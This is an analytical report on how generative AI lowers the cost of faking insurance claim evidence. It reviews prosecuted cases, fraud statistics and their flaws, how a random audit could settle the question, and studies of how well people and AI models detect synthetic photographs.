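Moynihan points out in *Deep Fakes*, an article for insurance agents, that staging a scene, retouching a photograph with professional software and coordinating a scheme with other people all took effort and left traces. A claimant with a phone and consumer software can now fake evidence in minutes. Baluch (2026), in *AI-created images in insurance fraud and the impacts on clients, advisors*, says it takes seconds and quotes a comparison of the process to dragging and dropping.

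Many people already have the tools. For its *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026), Verisk, a company that sells data and fraud-detection services to insurers, surveyed 1,000 American adults in December 2025 and January 2026. Of those surveyed, 57 percent had used AI editing tools, mostly on their phones, and 44 percent of those users called the result "very realistic". People tend to overrate their own work, so this is weak evidence of quality, but it suggests that many potential cheats would not expect a lack of skill to stop them.

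*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on quality. It reviews image generators available up to October 1, 2026. Current models can change one region of a picture and preserve the rest, and a user can correct visible flaws by asking for another revision. Some search the web for real places and logos to put in the background. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference pictures and can keep five characters consistent across images. These descriptions come from the companies that make the models, and Wu and colleagues caution that only tests on a specific task can establish how reliably a model keeps a scene coherent.

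Consistency matters because payers often ask for more than one photograph. Additional angles used to make forgery harder, since every picture had to show the same dent on the same door. Wu and colleagues conclude that agreement between images is only weak corroboration when all of them could have been made from the same reference material.

The review describes a market with several price tiers. Google and ByteDance sell fast, low-priced versions of their models to customers who want many images. Alibaba has published the weights of one of its models, the files needed to run it, so users can run it on their own machines and pay for hardware and electricity instead of paying per image. Wu and colleagues do not list prices. But if trial and error is affordable for a shop that needs thousands of product images, it is affordable for someone seeking a four-figure insurance payment.

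Criminal cases are starting to appear. The North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Guilford County woman faces insurance fraud, related charges for using AI* (2026) announces charges against a Greensboro woman over claims to Amex Assurance in November 2025. State agents accuse her of using an AI application to make her belongings look severely damaged, and of copying other pictures of damaged items from the internet. She sought $4,876 and faces five counts of insurance fraud and five of attempting to obtain property by false pretense. If these unproven accusations are correct, she used AI alongside the older method of copying pictures, and neither would have cost her much. An insurer may find the original of a copied picture by searching, but a generated picture has no original.

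Doug Townsend, who is responsible for Verisk's image forensics product, told Moynihan that household property claims offer the greatest opportunity for this kind of fraud, because such losses usually involve one party and no witnesses. In his example, a policyholder with a real leak adds pictures of luxury clothes altered to look moldy or wet, and sometimes fake receipts to show ownership. His reasoning is sound, though he has a product to sell. A car accident often involves another driver, and if the insurer pays for the repair directly, a mechanic will see the actual damage. Making a dent look deeper in a photograph therefore gains the driver little unless the insurer pays cash based on the photograph.

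### Invoices, medical certificates and case notes

Simple receipts were easy to forge before generative tools. The City of London Police describe a man who forged receipts from medical professionals on computers at home and in his local library, using logos he found online. Generative tools lower the already small cost of forging such documents. They save more on documents that need a convincing layout or pages of plausible professional prose.

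For The Asia Business Daily's *Insurance Fraud Combined with AI*, a journalist uploaded a hospital receipt to the image tool in ChatGPT-4o, a previous-generation image generator from OpenAI, and had three altered versions within a minute. The numbers, QR codes and official seals were almost perfect, but the Korean text was garbled. Wu and colleagues list several newer models, from 2026, whose makers advertise accurate lettering in many languages and document-style layouts, though accuracy still varies with the script, type size and page design.

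Altering a document with AI can take very little skill. Park (2026) reports in *Students using AI to fake doctor’s notes and skip school* that a middle school in South Korea's Gyeonggi Province reviewed one student's absences and found that the student had used AI to alter all 11 clinic notes handed in between May and November. No insurer was involved, but a medical certificate for a claim is a very similar document.

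In December 2025 South Korea's Busan District Court sentenced a man in his twenties to two years in prison under the country's special law on insurance fraud, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Created Medical Certificates with ChatGPT and Demanded Insurance Payouts*. He used ChatGPT to produce a version of a genuine Busan hospital certificate that showed a longer stay. He also forged papers to show that an acquaintance had been injured playing soccer. Over about a year from July 2024 he collected 150 million won, roughly $100,000, in 11 payments. The judge cited the seriousness of deceiving insurers and his failure to reach a settlement with them. The Korea Times' *Sophisticated AI-powered insurance fraud tests detection systems* (2026) calls it the first prison sentence for insurance fraud using AI.

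The same article describes a woman in her forties who filed 39 claims in three years for conditions ranging from broken fingers to cancer. She used AI to forge the documents' layout, the hospital seals and the doctors' signatures. Officials told the newspaper that filing claims by phone has made forgery easier, because the insurer receives a photograph of a document instead of the original. An industry official added that insurers may overlook inconsistencies when the claim is small.

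Unlike certificates, case notes are usually something a payer asks for after it has begun to have doubts. Two men who pleaded guilty to billing Minnesota's Medicaid program for services they never provided used ChatGPT to write client notes when payers wanted supporting records, according to the IRS's *Fraud tourists plead guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid fraud* (2026). Prosecutors said one of them also had relatives and associates write false notes, according to Fox Business' *Philadelphia men repeatedly traveled to Minneapolis to carry out $3.5M housing fraud*. Using a chatbot to write the notes instead leaves fewer potential witnesses.

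Asking a claimant for more paperwork is the cheapest form of audit, and it worked partly because a consistent set of false records was tedious to produce. A chatbot can now produce those records, so asking for paperwork reveals much less, and the insurer has to pay for an audit that checks with someone other than the claimant.

### Voices on the phone

An impostor who wanted to pass as a policyholder on the phone used to need a voice that fitted the customer's age, sex and accent, or an accomplice who had one. An impostor who has a recording of the customer can now clone the voice instead. When the impostor poses as a doctor or witness, the insurer has usually never heard that person speak, so any suitable synthetic voice will do and no accomplice is needed to provide it.

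There is much less evidence on faked voices in claims than on faked pictures and documents. Moynihan says the technology makes it possible to impersonate contractors or witnesses in audio, but gives no case. The best evidence of the quality of cloned voices comes from a related kind of fraud. Wu and colleagues cite 2026 press reports of a scheme against the Italian wealth manager Fideuram, in which fraudsters combined cloned voices of executives with fake message threads. The voices and messages supported each other, as a false invoice supports a false photograph.

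American prosecutors have described another use, involving Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. In June 2025 the agency that runs Medicare reported charges against five defendants in a $703 million scheme who allegedly used AI to create recordings of patients agreeing to receive products (CMS, 2025). Recorded consent is easier to fake than a live conversation because the forger chooses every word and does not have to respond to questions. An impostor on a live call still needs the policy number and the answers to security questions, and may have to take a return call on the customer's registered number. The Medicare defendants allegedly needed similar information, and got patients' identification numbers and health details through theft and deceptive marketing.

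### What stays costly

A false claim also needs things that generative tools do not supply. The claimant must have a policy in force and, to avoid an obvious red flag, must have paid premiums for some time before the supposed loss. The payout has to go to a bank account that the claimant controls and that investigators can trace. A car claim needs a vehicle that appears in an official register. An invoice from a garage should match the garage's own books, which it did not in Miss A's case. The claim also has to fit the claimant's history.

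Old-fashioned fraud cases show how these requirements expose people. The man who forged medical receipts at the library collected the money through accounts he had opened in his grandmother's name without her knowledge. Another man reported a theft of Lego sets, and when the City of London Police searched his home, they found a large quantity of matching Lego on display in the living room. He had also claimed under a second name and address. Police traced that policy's bank details to him, and the Passport Office and the DVLA, the British driver and vehicle licensing agency, confirmed that the supporting identity documents were fraudulent. His computer held copies of fake invoices. More convincing invoices would not have changed the information police got from the bank, the Passport Office or the DVLA.

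Cheap fake evidence makes it worthwhile to file many small false claims, but a long history of claims can itself reveal the fraud. The City of London Police caught a man who had made £31,000 from many small claims because the policies shared phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. The South Korean woman's insurer became suspicious because of how often she claimed, compared her papers with the hospitals' records and found the forgeries. She had filed 39 claims and obtained 25 million won, about $17,000, or roughly $435 per claim. Claims that small might have passed unnoticed individually.

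These obstacles only work if the payer checks. The Bradford man's insurer paid him almost £60,000 before anyone established that he had been in the UK. An insurer that settles a claim automatically, on a photograph and an invoice, is unlikely to check the garage's or hospital's records. The obstacles also barely affect ordinary customers, who already have a policy, a bank account, a registered car and an unremarkable history. Before generative tools, a customer thinking of padding a claim or inventing a small one may have lacked only the evidence.

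### Opportunists and rings

Synthetic media therefore help different cheats in different ways. A one-off opportunist, like the woman accused in North Carolina, has a real account with the insurer and wants a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. Such a person has no forger to turn to and no reason to learn forgery for a single claim, so the expense and effort of faking evidence used to weigh heavily against the small gain. Cheaper and easier fabrication probably changes more decisions in this group than in any other.

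A ring that produces claims in bulk could always spread the cost of a good letterhead or a helpful clinic over hundreds of claims. Identities that will pass as genuine customers or patients are scarcer. Two marketing company executives in the Medicare case allegedly sold the fake consent recordings together with stolen patient data, according to Insurance Business' *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect*. The recordings would have been of little use without the data. AI helps a ring mainly with volume, since each stolen identity can now have its own recording or set of notes. It also lets a ring vary its documents at no cost instead of reusing them, which makes bulk fraud harder to spot. Duplicated bills contributed to one of the strongest red flags at the European insurer.

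The Busan man and the woman with 39 claims fall between these groups. Each kept claiming for a year or more with no organization behind them, apart from the acquaintance whose injury the man invented. Such a person would once have needed real skill or a cooperative doctor. The tools may cause the most visible growth among repeat claimants working alone, because their claim histories expose them. Successful one-off cheats have no such history, so prosecuted cases are a poor guide to how common each type is. Wu and colleagues say that public reports cannot measure how often people misuse current image models.

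### Whether the tools make cheating feel less wrong

Generative tools could also plausibly reduce the moral discomfort of committing fraud. A claimant can edit a photograph without asking a garage owner to lie. The same app can brighten a picture or make a dent look deeper, so going from an innocent edit to a dishonest one is a small, private step.

The main evidence is Verisk's survey, in which 36 percent of respondents said they were at least "somewhat likely" to edit evidence for a claim. The best-known figure is the 55 percent among Gen Z, the youngest adults. The share was 49 percent among millennials, 28 percent in Generation X and 12 percent among baby boomers. Verisk publishes paraphrases of the question instead of the questionnaire. One describes "a small, rule-bending edit to a claim photo or document", and the other describes a small edit to strengthen a claim, "even if it breaks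 insurer rules".

Neither version mentions a false loss or a larger payment, so people could answer yes whether they would crop out a messy kitchen or add water damage to a sofa. Answers to a separate question suggest that many respondents had mild edits in mind. When asked which edits were acceptable, 52 percent chose adjusting the brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see, 15 percent chose exaggerating the damage, 13 percent chose creating a picture of damage that never occurred, and 11 percent chose altering the amounts on an invoice or receipt. Since 36 percent would make a small edit and 15 percent accept exaggeration, at least 21 percent of the sample would make the edit without approving of exaggeration. These people either had a harmless edit in mind or would do something they consider wrong.

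The survey cannot show that AI has made fraud feel less wrong to anyone, because Verisk asked these questions only once. The gap between generations is too wide to be chance, but younger people may always have been more relaxed about insurance claims. It would be more useful to compare people who use editing tools with people of the same age who do not, but Verisk does not publish that comparison. The answers are also hypothetical, and Verisk sells a remedy for the problem it describes.

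People's beliefs about how often others cheat may matter more than the tools do. Verisk found that 62 percent of consumers think people use AI to manipulate documents for insurance claims often or very often, and 29 percent think it happens more than half of the time. Dionne and colleagues estimated that 8 percent of the European insurer's claims were false by any method. In the Verisk survey, 41 percent said they knew someone who had used AI to alter or create a picture, video or document for financial gain. That figure does not measure how common such fraud is, because the question also covered product returns and online sales, and several respondents can know the same person. But a claimant who believes that most people cheat can more easily excuse doing the same, and exaggerated reports of AI fraud could strengthen that excuse.

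Some claimants may feel no discomfort because they do not think they are cheating. Verisk also surveyed 300 American claims professionals, and 53 percent believed that at least half of the policyholders who alter photographs or documents do not realize that this may count as fraud. The consumers' answers cast some doubt on that impression, since 65 percent said it was unacceptable to make damage look worse, whatever its cause, and 60 percent expected legal action or criminal charges for altering evidence.

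The 15 percent who accept exaggeration are the most worrying group, because their consciences would not stop them. Only the trouble of faking evidence and the fear of getting caught might hold them back. Generative tools have removed most of that trouble, and just 21 percent of consumers think insurers are "very likely" to detect an edited photograph.

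## How much insurance fraud there is, and how much of it uses AI

If generative tools have tempted more people to cheat, insurers' fraud figures should eventually show it. Insurers count the false claims they catch. Trade groups and researchers estimate all fraud, including fraud that nobody caught. Polling firms ask claims managers or the public what they think is happening. News reports often put these figures side by side as though they measured the same thing.

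The amount of fraud an insurer detects depends on how many false claims it receives and how many of them it finds. An insurer that receives 1,000 false claims and finds 300 reports the same total as one that receives 600 and finds half. A rise in detected fraud can therefore mean more fraud, better investigation or both. Estimates of all fraud include undetected cases, but they depend on assumptions about the fraud nobody found. A survey of claims staff can show what they have noticed, but not how often fraud happens.

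### What British insurers catch

Each year, the ABI adds up the fraud that insurers detect in general insurance, which covers cars, homes and travel but excludes life insurance. *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts* (Hughes, 2026) reports the ABI's figures for 2025, published in October 2026. In the table, the averages for 2023 and 2024 are the value divided by the number of claims.

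| Year | Detected claims | Value | Average claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 88,100 | £1.14 billion | about £12,900 |
| 2024 | 98,400 | £1.16 billion | about £11,800 |
| 2025 | 93,900 | £1.34 billion | £14,300 |

Cheap fakes affect the decision to commit fraud most when the claim is small, so a wave of them should raise the number of cases and lower the average value. That happened in 2024, but in 2025 the number of cases fell and the average value rose. Hughes takes the higher average as a sign that fraudsters increasingly want bigger payouts. More expensive repairs would also raise it, and the average was higher still in 2022, at £14,600. Neither year's figures establish much about synthetic media, because they exclude undetected fakes.

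The yearly changes in the count are also close in size to the corrections to it. *Allianz turns to AI to tackle huge spike in insurance fraud* (Garlick, 2025) gave the ABI's count for 2023 as 84,400, but a year later the ABI was using 88,100. For 2024, the ABI's release gives 98,400 cases, while the trade outlet Insurance News reported 96,500. Hughes reports a fall of 2.7 percent in 2025, which fits only the lower number, because the fall from 98,400 would be 4.6 percent.

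Motor insurance accounts for more than half of the detected cases, and its count rose from 51,700 in 2024 to 51,900 in 2025. The average number of motor policies in force rose by 4 percent over the same year, according to *General insurance value measures data 2025* from the FCA, the British financial regulator. The number of detected cases per policy therefore probably fell slightly, although the FCA covers only policies sold to consumers and the ABI includes commercial vehicles. The value of detected motor fraud still rose, from £576 million to £625 million. More than two-thirds of the increase in the overall total came from other kinds of insurance.

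Exaggerated claims are the most common type of detected fraud, worth £466 million in 2024. The ABI does not say in its release whether that sum covers only the exaggerated part of each claim or the whole claim. The difference can be large, as with Miss A's altered invoice. If insurers record the full value of every exaggerated claim they refuse, the total overstates what dishonest customers would have gained.

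The average value of a fraudulent claim varies widely between insurers, depending on the business they write. Simms (2026) reports in *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* that Zurich found 4,359 false claims in 12 months across casualty, motor and property insurance, or about £25,000 each. In *Can you spot the fake claim?*, the software company SAS gives a much higher average of £84,000, nearly six times the ABI's, and reports that one claim in seven is "proven to be fraudulent". SAS credits these numbers to Adyen, a payments company.

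### The American total

American articles usually put insurance fraud at $308.6 billion a year. Araullo (2026), in *Generative AI rewrites the playbook on insurance fraud*, traces this figure to a 2022 study by the Coalition Against Insurance Fraud, an alliance of insurers, consumer groups and government bodies. The Coalition added up separate estimates for different kinds of insurance rather than counting cases. The largest estimates were for life insurance, at $74.7 billion, and the public health programs Medicare and Medicaid, at $68.7 billion. Private health insurance, workers' compensation, disability insurance, car theft and premiums that customers avoid by giving false details account for much of the rest.

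Insurance Thought Leadership's *Gen AI Fuels Insurance Fraud Arms Race* attributes roughly $45 billion of fraud to property-casualty insurance, which covers cars, homes and liability. Only about 15 percent of all insurance fraud is therefore in the branch where photographs of damage would normally matter.

The estimate of roughly $308 billion a year in insurance fraud includes Medicare and Medicaid fraud, where taxpayers bear much of the loss, and lies told to lower premiums, such as a false statement about where a car is parked overnight. Some articles describe it too narrowly. *How Insurers Are Responding to The Rise of GenAI-Fueled Auto Insurance Fraud* (Hever, 2026) presents it as the amount insurers lose, and *Deepfakes Put Insurers in Deep Water* (Thiel) says insurers pay over $300 billion in fraudulent claims.

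Hever adds that this raises each American family's premiums by $700. Insurify's *The AI Fraud Onslaught* gives a range of $400 to $700, which it attributes to the FBI. That range cannot come from the Coalition's total, because $308.6 billion divided among about 130 million households is more than $2,300 each.

Estimates for property-casualty insurance alone also disagree. In *AI and the Fight Against Property and Casualty Fraud*, Kamalapurkar, Canaan and Sharma (2025), of the consultancy Deloitte, put the annual loss at $122 billion, or 40 percent of all insurance fraud. The difference from the Coalition's $45 billion seems to be one of definition, since adding the Coalition's estimates for workers' compensation, avoided premiums and car theft gives about $121.5 billion. Kamalapurkar and colleagues also estimate that 10 percent of property-casualty claims are fraudulent, whereas Thiel describes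 one in ten losses as "found fraudulent", which would mean that somebody had investigated them.

The Coalition's figure is a single estimate from 2022, before most people had access to generative tools, so it cannot show any change due to AI. Claims Journal (2026) nevertheless cites it as a sign of how quickly AI fraud has developed.

### What a second look at claim files can add

Experts can estimate hidden fraud more directly by rereading a sample of claim files, including those for claims the insurer paid. The Massachusetts exercise that Derrig cites gave an estimate of 5 to 10 percent for injury claims, and the 8 percent used to calibrate the European insurer's audit policy falls within that range.

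The estimated fraud rate depends on how many of the four sets of reviewers must agree that a claim is suspicious. Requiring all four to agree gives a rate of zero, while accepting any one set's suspicion could give a rate as high as 40 percent. The range of 5 to 10 percent is a better measure of how often experienced people become suspicious than of how many claimants lied.

Synthetic media also make it harder to measure fraud by reviewing claims a second time, because the reviewer sees the same photographs and invoices that the insurer saw. *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud*, from the actuarial firm Milliman, reports that even highly trained experts struggle to identify AI-manipulated images. A second review would find fraud that leaves traces in the file, such as an account that contradicts a medical note, but would miss a claim whose false documents all agree.

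### Where the AI figures come from

Aviva (2026) reported more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025. eWeek put that total in a headline about AI-doctored claims, but it covers every method of fraud. It is also the first total to include Direct Line, which Aviva bought in July 2025, so a comparison with earlier years would mix growth in fraud with growth in the company.

Insurance Business' *Insurance fraud in UK climbs to record £1.16 billion* gives a rough idea of the merger's effect. It reports that Aviva blocked over 6,000 fraudulent claims worth more than £60 million in the first half of 2025, before it bought Direct Line. At that rate, the full-year total would be about 12,000 claims worth £120 million. The remaining third of the claims in Aviva's annual total, and nearly half of the value, would have to come from Direct Line, a busier second half or a broader definition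 of fraud. The definition may well be broader, since the annual total counts "suspect" claims, some of which could be honest.

The value of motor fraud detected in Aviva's British business, excluding Direct Line, rose by 39 percent. Aviva puts this down to more high-value attempts to inflate claims for repairs, car hire and injuries. It also reports a growing number of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, but doesn't say how many.

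Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* reports that the insurer detected £86.8 million of fraud in 2025, up 71 percent from £50.9 million. Admiral links the rise to customers exaggerating their claims and to its own improved detection, and says that manipulated images and documents contributed. Claims Journal wrote that Admiral reported a 71 percent increase in fraud, "driven in part by AI-generated evidence". That omits the improved detection and presents a rise in detected fraud as a rise in fraud committed.

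Admiral's examples show how loosely people use the AI label. It lists five recent claims as involving AI-doctored or digitally altered evidence. In one, the claimant used an AI filter to make a designer watch look damaged. Two others involved Photoshop, one used a photo of a car edited to show a second number plate, and one used pictures of damaged luggage from the internet. Admiral's claims handlers say that people increasingly use AI to exaggerate claims, but that many of the images are amateurish.

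Allianz's figure has changed the most as people have repeated it. According to the British magazine DESIblitz, Allianz said that cases in which people used apps to distort real images, videos and documents rose by 300 percent between 2021-22 and 2022-23. The industry calls these "shallowfakes" because they are genuine pictures edited with ordinary software such as Photoshop, rather than new ones generated with AI.

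PetaPixel's *Fraudsters Are Editing Photos of Damaged Vehicles to Claim Insurance* (2024) applies the 300 percent rise only to pictures of cars and credits the figure to Zurich as well as Allianz. Thiel places the rise between 2022 and 2023. Insurance News' *'Shallowfake' images fuel motor fraud* reports that cases tripled, although a 300 percent rise means they quadrupled. The Institutes, an American body that trains insurance staff, describes the images as "AI-manipulated" and cautions that the number may not hold true.

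DESIblitz and PetaPixel probably give the right years, since both followed the original announcement closely. Swiss Re's *How deepfakes, disinformation and AI amplify insurance fraud* cites an Allianz announcement from April 2024, whose headline reported that the insurer had prevented 29 percent more fraud overall. The 300 percent increase therefore ended more than three years ago and came largely from conventional editing. Reports also repeat the figure without a starting number, so it could mean a rise from 10 cases to 40 or from 1,000 to 4,000.

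The only widely quoted number of AI cases comes from Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers). It estimates that "AI-enhanced" insurance fraud in the United States grew from fewer than 20,000 cases in 2022 to more than 80,000 in 2025, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. Press reports give no method for the estimate and no definition of "AI-enhanced", which could mean a wholly generated accident scene or a genuine letter that a chatbot polished. British insurers detected 93,900 frauds of every kind in 2025, and Britain has about a fifth of America's population, so even if the estimate is right, AI would account for a small part of American insurance fraud.

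In Verisk's survey of claims professionals, 98 percent agreed that AI editing tools were fueling a rise in "digital media fraud". The claim that 98 percent of insurers see a rise comes from this survey, but respondents answered as individuals, and several may work for the same insurer. Verisk also found that 99 percent had come across manipulated or AI-altered documentation. That figure doesn't measure how common such documents are, because a manager who has overseen thousands of claims will almost certainly have seen at least one, whether they turn up in one claim in ten or one in ten thousand.

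Figures on voice clones and other synthetic speech usually come from Pindrop, which sells security software to call centers. According to Insurify, Pindrop found that synthetic voice attacks on insurers increased by 475 percent in 2024. Pindrop counts suspicious calls, and the caller may want policy details or account access instead of a claim payment. Many call centers reported about seven potential cases a day, an increase of more than 1,300 percent, which implies an earlier rate of about one every two days. Araullo also repeats Deloitte's projection that American fraud losses tied to generative AI will reach $40 billion by 2027, but most of that fraud is outside insurance.

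### Whether the rise is real

No insurer or trade body appears to have published the share of its detected fraud that involves synthetic media. The ABI mentions AI in its 2024 release without counting cases, and Insurance Times points out that the ABI's total doesn't show how people committed the fraud. The evidence on whether AI has caused a surge is therefore indirect.

Insurers and software companies believe that AI has increased fraud, and they have reasons beyond the weak statistics. Faking evidence has become much cheaper, and a South Korean court has imprisoned a man who used ChatGPT to do it. Claims staff at Aviva and Admiral report seeing more fake evidence. In Verisk's survey, 76 percent of managers said that manipulated submissions had become more sophisticated over the past year. *Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud* (Cawley, 2026) covers a November 2026 report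 that also attributes a major rise in fake claims to AI.

Counts of detected fraud may also understate a surge, because the best fakes are not caught. Two-thirds of the managers Verisk surveyed believe that digital media fraud goes undetected often or very often. If they are right, fraud could be rising steeply even when the detected count is flat, or falling as the ABI's did in 2025.

Most of the growth in published totals may instead have ordinary causes. Aviva's total grew through a merger, and Admiral credits part of its increase to better detection. Garlick reports that Allianz UK detected £92.6 million of fraud in the first half of 2025, 34 percent more than a year earlier, but the insurer's growth included frauds that require real cars on the road. According to Insurance Business' *Allianz UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud*, staged accidents rose by 84 percent in 2025, and accidents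 that a fraudster engineers with an unsuspecting driver rose by 61 percent. Aviva, by contrast, saw fraudsters move away from staged collisions. Because two large insurers report opposite trends in the same type of fraud, a trend at one company is poor evidence about the whole country.

Definitions have widened too. Insurance Times uses "synthetic fraud" for claims that rely on artificially created documents, media or identities, which would include those of the man who forged medical receipts on a library computer. An insurer that adopts such a category will count in it cases that it would previously have filed under forgery, so the category will grow quickly from zero.

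Many of the most prominent warnings about AI fraud come from companies that sell anti-fraud products, including SAS, Verisk and Pindrop. SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat* reports that only 7 percent of anti-fraud professionals think their organization is more than moderately prepared for fraud that uses AI, then promotes the company's own image detector. These companies see more suspect material than most people do, and their warnings may be right, but their commercial interest affects which numbers they collect and publicize.

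Even a real increase in detected fraud would not prove that more people cheat. In Schiller's model without screening, the insurer audits more when fakes become cheaper, and the false share of claims stays the same. With the European insurer's figures, the insurer in the model would catch about 18 percent more false claims if evidence that had cost €200 to fake became free. An insurer that investigates more claims because it is worried about AI could also detect more fraud without any increase in cheating.

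People may also use AI for fraud they would have committed anyway. Someone who would have copied a picture of a broken suitcase from the internet in 2021 can now generate one. The share of fraud that uses AI then rises while total fraud stays the same. The motor figures for 2025 fit this explanation better than a surge in fraud, because Aviva sees AI images mainly in motor claims, yet the number of detected motor frauds across the industry hardly changed.

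The use of AI in false claims has very probably grown, since claims staff, prosecutors and surveys all point to an increase. The evidence that it has increased the total amount of fraud is much weaker, but the published figures do not rule out a large increase in fraud among the small claims that insurers pay without looking closely.

### A measurement that would settle it

Random audits could measure how much insurance fraud there is and how much of it uses AI. An insurer would pick claims at random from those it had decided to pay, including those due for automatic settlement, and audit each one fully, with or without red flags. Auditors would have to act quickly, because an engineer cannot inspect a dent after a garage has repaired it. They would also need evidence directly from third parties, such as a garage's books, hospital records or a shop's sales records, because experts who only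 re-examined the photographs would miss the best fakes.

For each claim, the auditors would record separately whether it was false and whether anyone had used AI to make or alter the evidence. A burglary victim who used AI to recreate a lost receipt for a laptop he really owned would be recorded as having made a true claim with AI, and a driver who staged a collision and photographed the real damage as having made a false claim without it. Otherwise, every customer who brightened a picture with an AI tool could be counted as a fraudster. Scaling up the false claims found in the sample and adding those the insurer had already detected would give an estimate of total fraud and of the share that used AI.

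The sample would need only a few thousand claims a year. If 1 percent of paid claims rest on false evidence made with AI, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. An insurer that found ten could infer only that the true rate was plausibly between 0.5 and 1.8 percent. It would need about 2,300 audits in each year to have an 80 percent chance of noticing a doubling from 1 to 2 percent between two years. At the European insurer's cost of €280 an audit, that comes to about €640,000 a year, or 5 percent of the €13 million it would spend on auditing claims with red flags.

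To tell whether fraud has risen or detection has improved, the insurer would have to keep its definitions and audit methods the same each year and, after a merger, report results for the same group of companies. It could also run the same image checks on random samples of photographs from 2021 and 2026 claim files, which would show whether altered pictures had become more common or insurers had become better at noticing them. The comparison would probably understate any rise, because newer fakes are harder to spot.

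Because the Massachusetts reviewers agreed so little, two auditors should judge each claim without seeing each other's verdicts, and the insurer should publish how often they differ. The method would work best for damaged cars and lost belongings. Even a full audit may not establish whether a claim for a sore neck after a collision is true, so the amount of fraud in those claims would remain uncertain.

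## How well fakes are detected, and what checking costs

Random audits would measure how many fakes an insurer has already paid for. To refuse payment, the insurer has to recognize a false picture, document or voice while the claim is still open, and the check is worthwhile only if it costs less than it saves.

### What a payer can check

The quickest check is for a claims handler to look at the picture. Handlers can catch the clumsier fakes by spotting shadows that fall the wrong way, repeated textures and nonsensical lettering. They can also read the file's metadata, which a phone or editing program writes into a picture to record details such as the time, device and software used. A photograph of a July burglary needs explaining if its metadata dates it to March. But *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of combined detectors, points out that files routinely lose their metadata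 when people share them, so missing metadata proves nothing. The Institutes warns that people can also falsify metadata.

The pixels of a camera sensor respond to light slightly unevenly, which leaves the same faint noise pattern in every picture the camera takes. Generated pictures lack this pattern. Compression also leaves marks, and an altered part of a picture may carry different marks from the rest. *Advanced Synthetic Image Detection Using Hybrid Feature Extraction* (Krishnan, Uppina and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that distinguished AI pictures from camera photographs with 95 percent accuracy using sensor noise and 98 percent using compression marks. The AI pictures came from older tools, including DALL-E and Stable Diffusion.

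Image generators leave traces too. Many of them work on a compressed version of a picture and then convert it into pixels, which slightly alters the fine detail. Developers train detection software on large sets of real and generated pictures so that it can score new pictures for these traces.

Some AI companies, including Google with SynthID, make detection easier by adding an invisible watermark, a pattern in the pixels that their own software can recognize. Others attach a signed record to the file, which cameras can also do when they take a picture. A watermark is strong evidence that a picture is AI-generated, but an insurer can't assume that a picture without one is real. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) explains that some commercial generators don't add a watermark, models that people run on their own computers skip it, and further processing can remove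 it.

An insurer can also search past claims and the web for the same picture. In one case that The Institutes describes, a fraudster copied a picture of a van from social media, added a cracked bumper and submitted it with a false invoice for over $1,000. Investigators found the original online.

The same idea can be applied to stories and voices. In *Dialogue to Detection*, Akram, Htait and colleagues (2026) worked with staff from the British company Domestic & General to design a system that compares each caller's story and voice with those in earlier claims. It also looks for warning signs in the customer's records, such as a claim within 30 days of buying the policy. The records count for 40 percent of the final score, and the story and voice for 30 percent each. Because privacy law keeps researchers from using real calls, they built the system on computer-generated ones, which can't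 show how many real cheats it would catch.

The last kind of check compares the claim with independent facts, such as a garage's books or the weather on the day. Insurers can combine several checks, as in a system SAS built for an insurer facing a surge of fake receipts. It reads the text, looks for signs of manipulation and uses a language model to judge whether the contents make sense. The resulting risk score can lead to automatic approval, human review or rejection.

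### People and AI models on the same photographs

Tan and colleagues published the most relevant experiment on photographs in June 2026. They collected 200 real pictures of the kind people submit in consumer disputes and insurance claims, 20 in each of ten categories, including car damage, household damage and receipts. A language model described each picture, and six image generators each made a fake from the description, for a total of 1,200 fakes. 136 adults with no forensic training each judged ten real and ten fake pictures.

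Participants were right 64.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They accepted 34.6 percent of the fakes and rejected 35.8 percent of the real photographs. With car damage, they accepted 28 percent of the fakes and rejected 38 percent of the real pictures. They rejected real receipts most often, at 51 percent. Their reasons included creases, warped paper and crooked lines of text, all of which are normal in a receipt that has been in someone's pocket. Telling handlers to look harder for odd details could therefore make them reject more real receipts.

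Participants caught 93 percent of the pictures from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5 percent of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, also marketed as Nano Banana Pro. The fastest fifth of answers were 72 percent correct and the slowest fifth 61 percent, probably because people spent longer on the hard cases.

Tan and colleagues gave the same pictures to four general-purpose AI models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. None of the models called a real photograph synthetic, but on average they caught only 44 percent of the fakes, and 6 percent of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The models may still wrongly flag some real photographs, because a tool that makes no mistakes on 200 of them could have a long-run error rate of up to about 1.5 percent.

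Combining several models catches fewer fakes than their individual error rates suggest, because the models often miss the same ones. If the four models' mistakes had been unrelated, about 10 percent of the fakes would have gotten past all four. The actual figure was 39 percent. People made different mistakes from the models. One participant rejected a picture of burnt toast beside freshly diced tomatoes because nobody would serve them together, while all four models accepted it. Even so, most people and most models were both wrong on 15 percent of the pictures.

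Claims handlers could be better or worse at spotting fakes than the participants in this experiment. The participants knew that some pictures were synthetic, which probably made them more suspicious than a handler usually is. But they had no case file to compare the pictures with, and they couldn't zoom in. All of the fakes were entirely generated, whereas a claimant may edit a real photograph.

Professional experience doesn't seem to be enough to detect faked crash images. In *Accidents that never happened*, a Milliman report, Gaweda, van Es and colleagues (2025) found that experienced professionals were only 50 percent accurate at spotting AI-manipulated pictures of car damage, no better than chance. The untrained participants in the other study were about 67 percent accurate on car damage, perhaps because wholly generated pictures are easier to spot than altered ones. The 50 percent figure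 doesn't show whether the professionals accepted nearly everything or rejected half of the real pictures, and these mistakes would cost an insurer very different amounts. Gaweda and colleagues also report mixed results for off-the-shelf detection tools, and add that many online tools require the insurer to upload customers' data.

### Unfamiliar generators, compressed files and small edits

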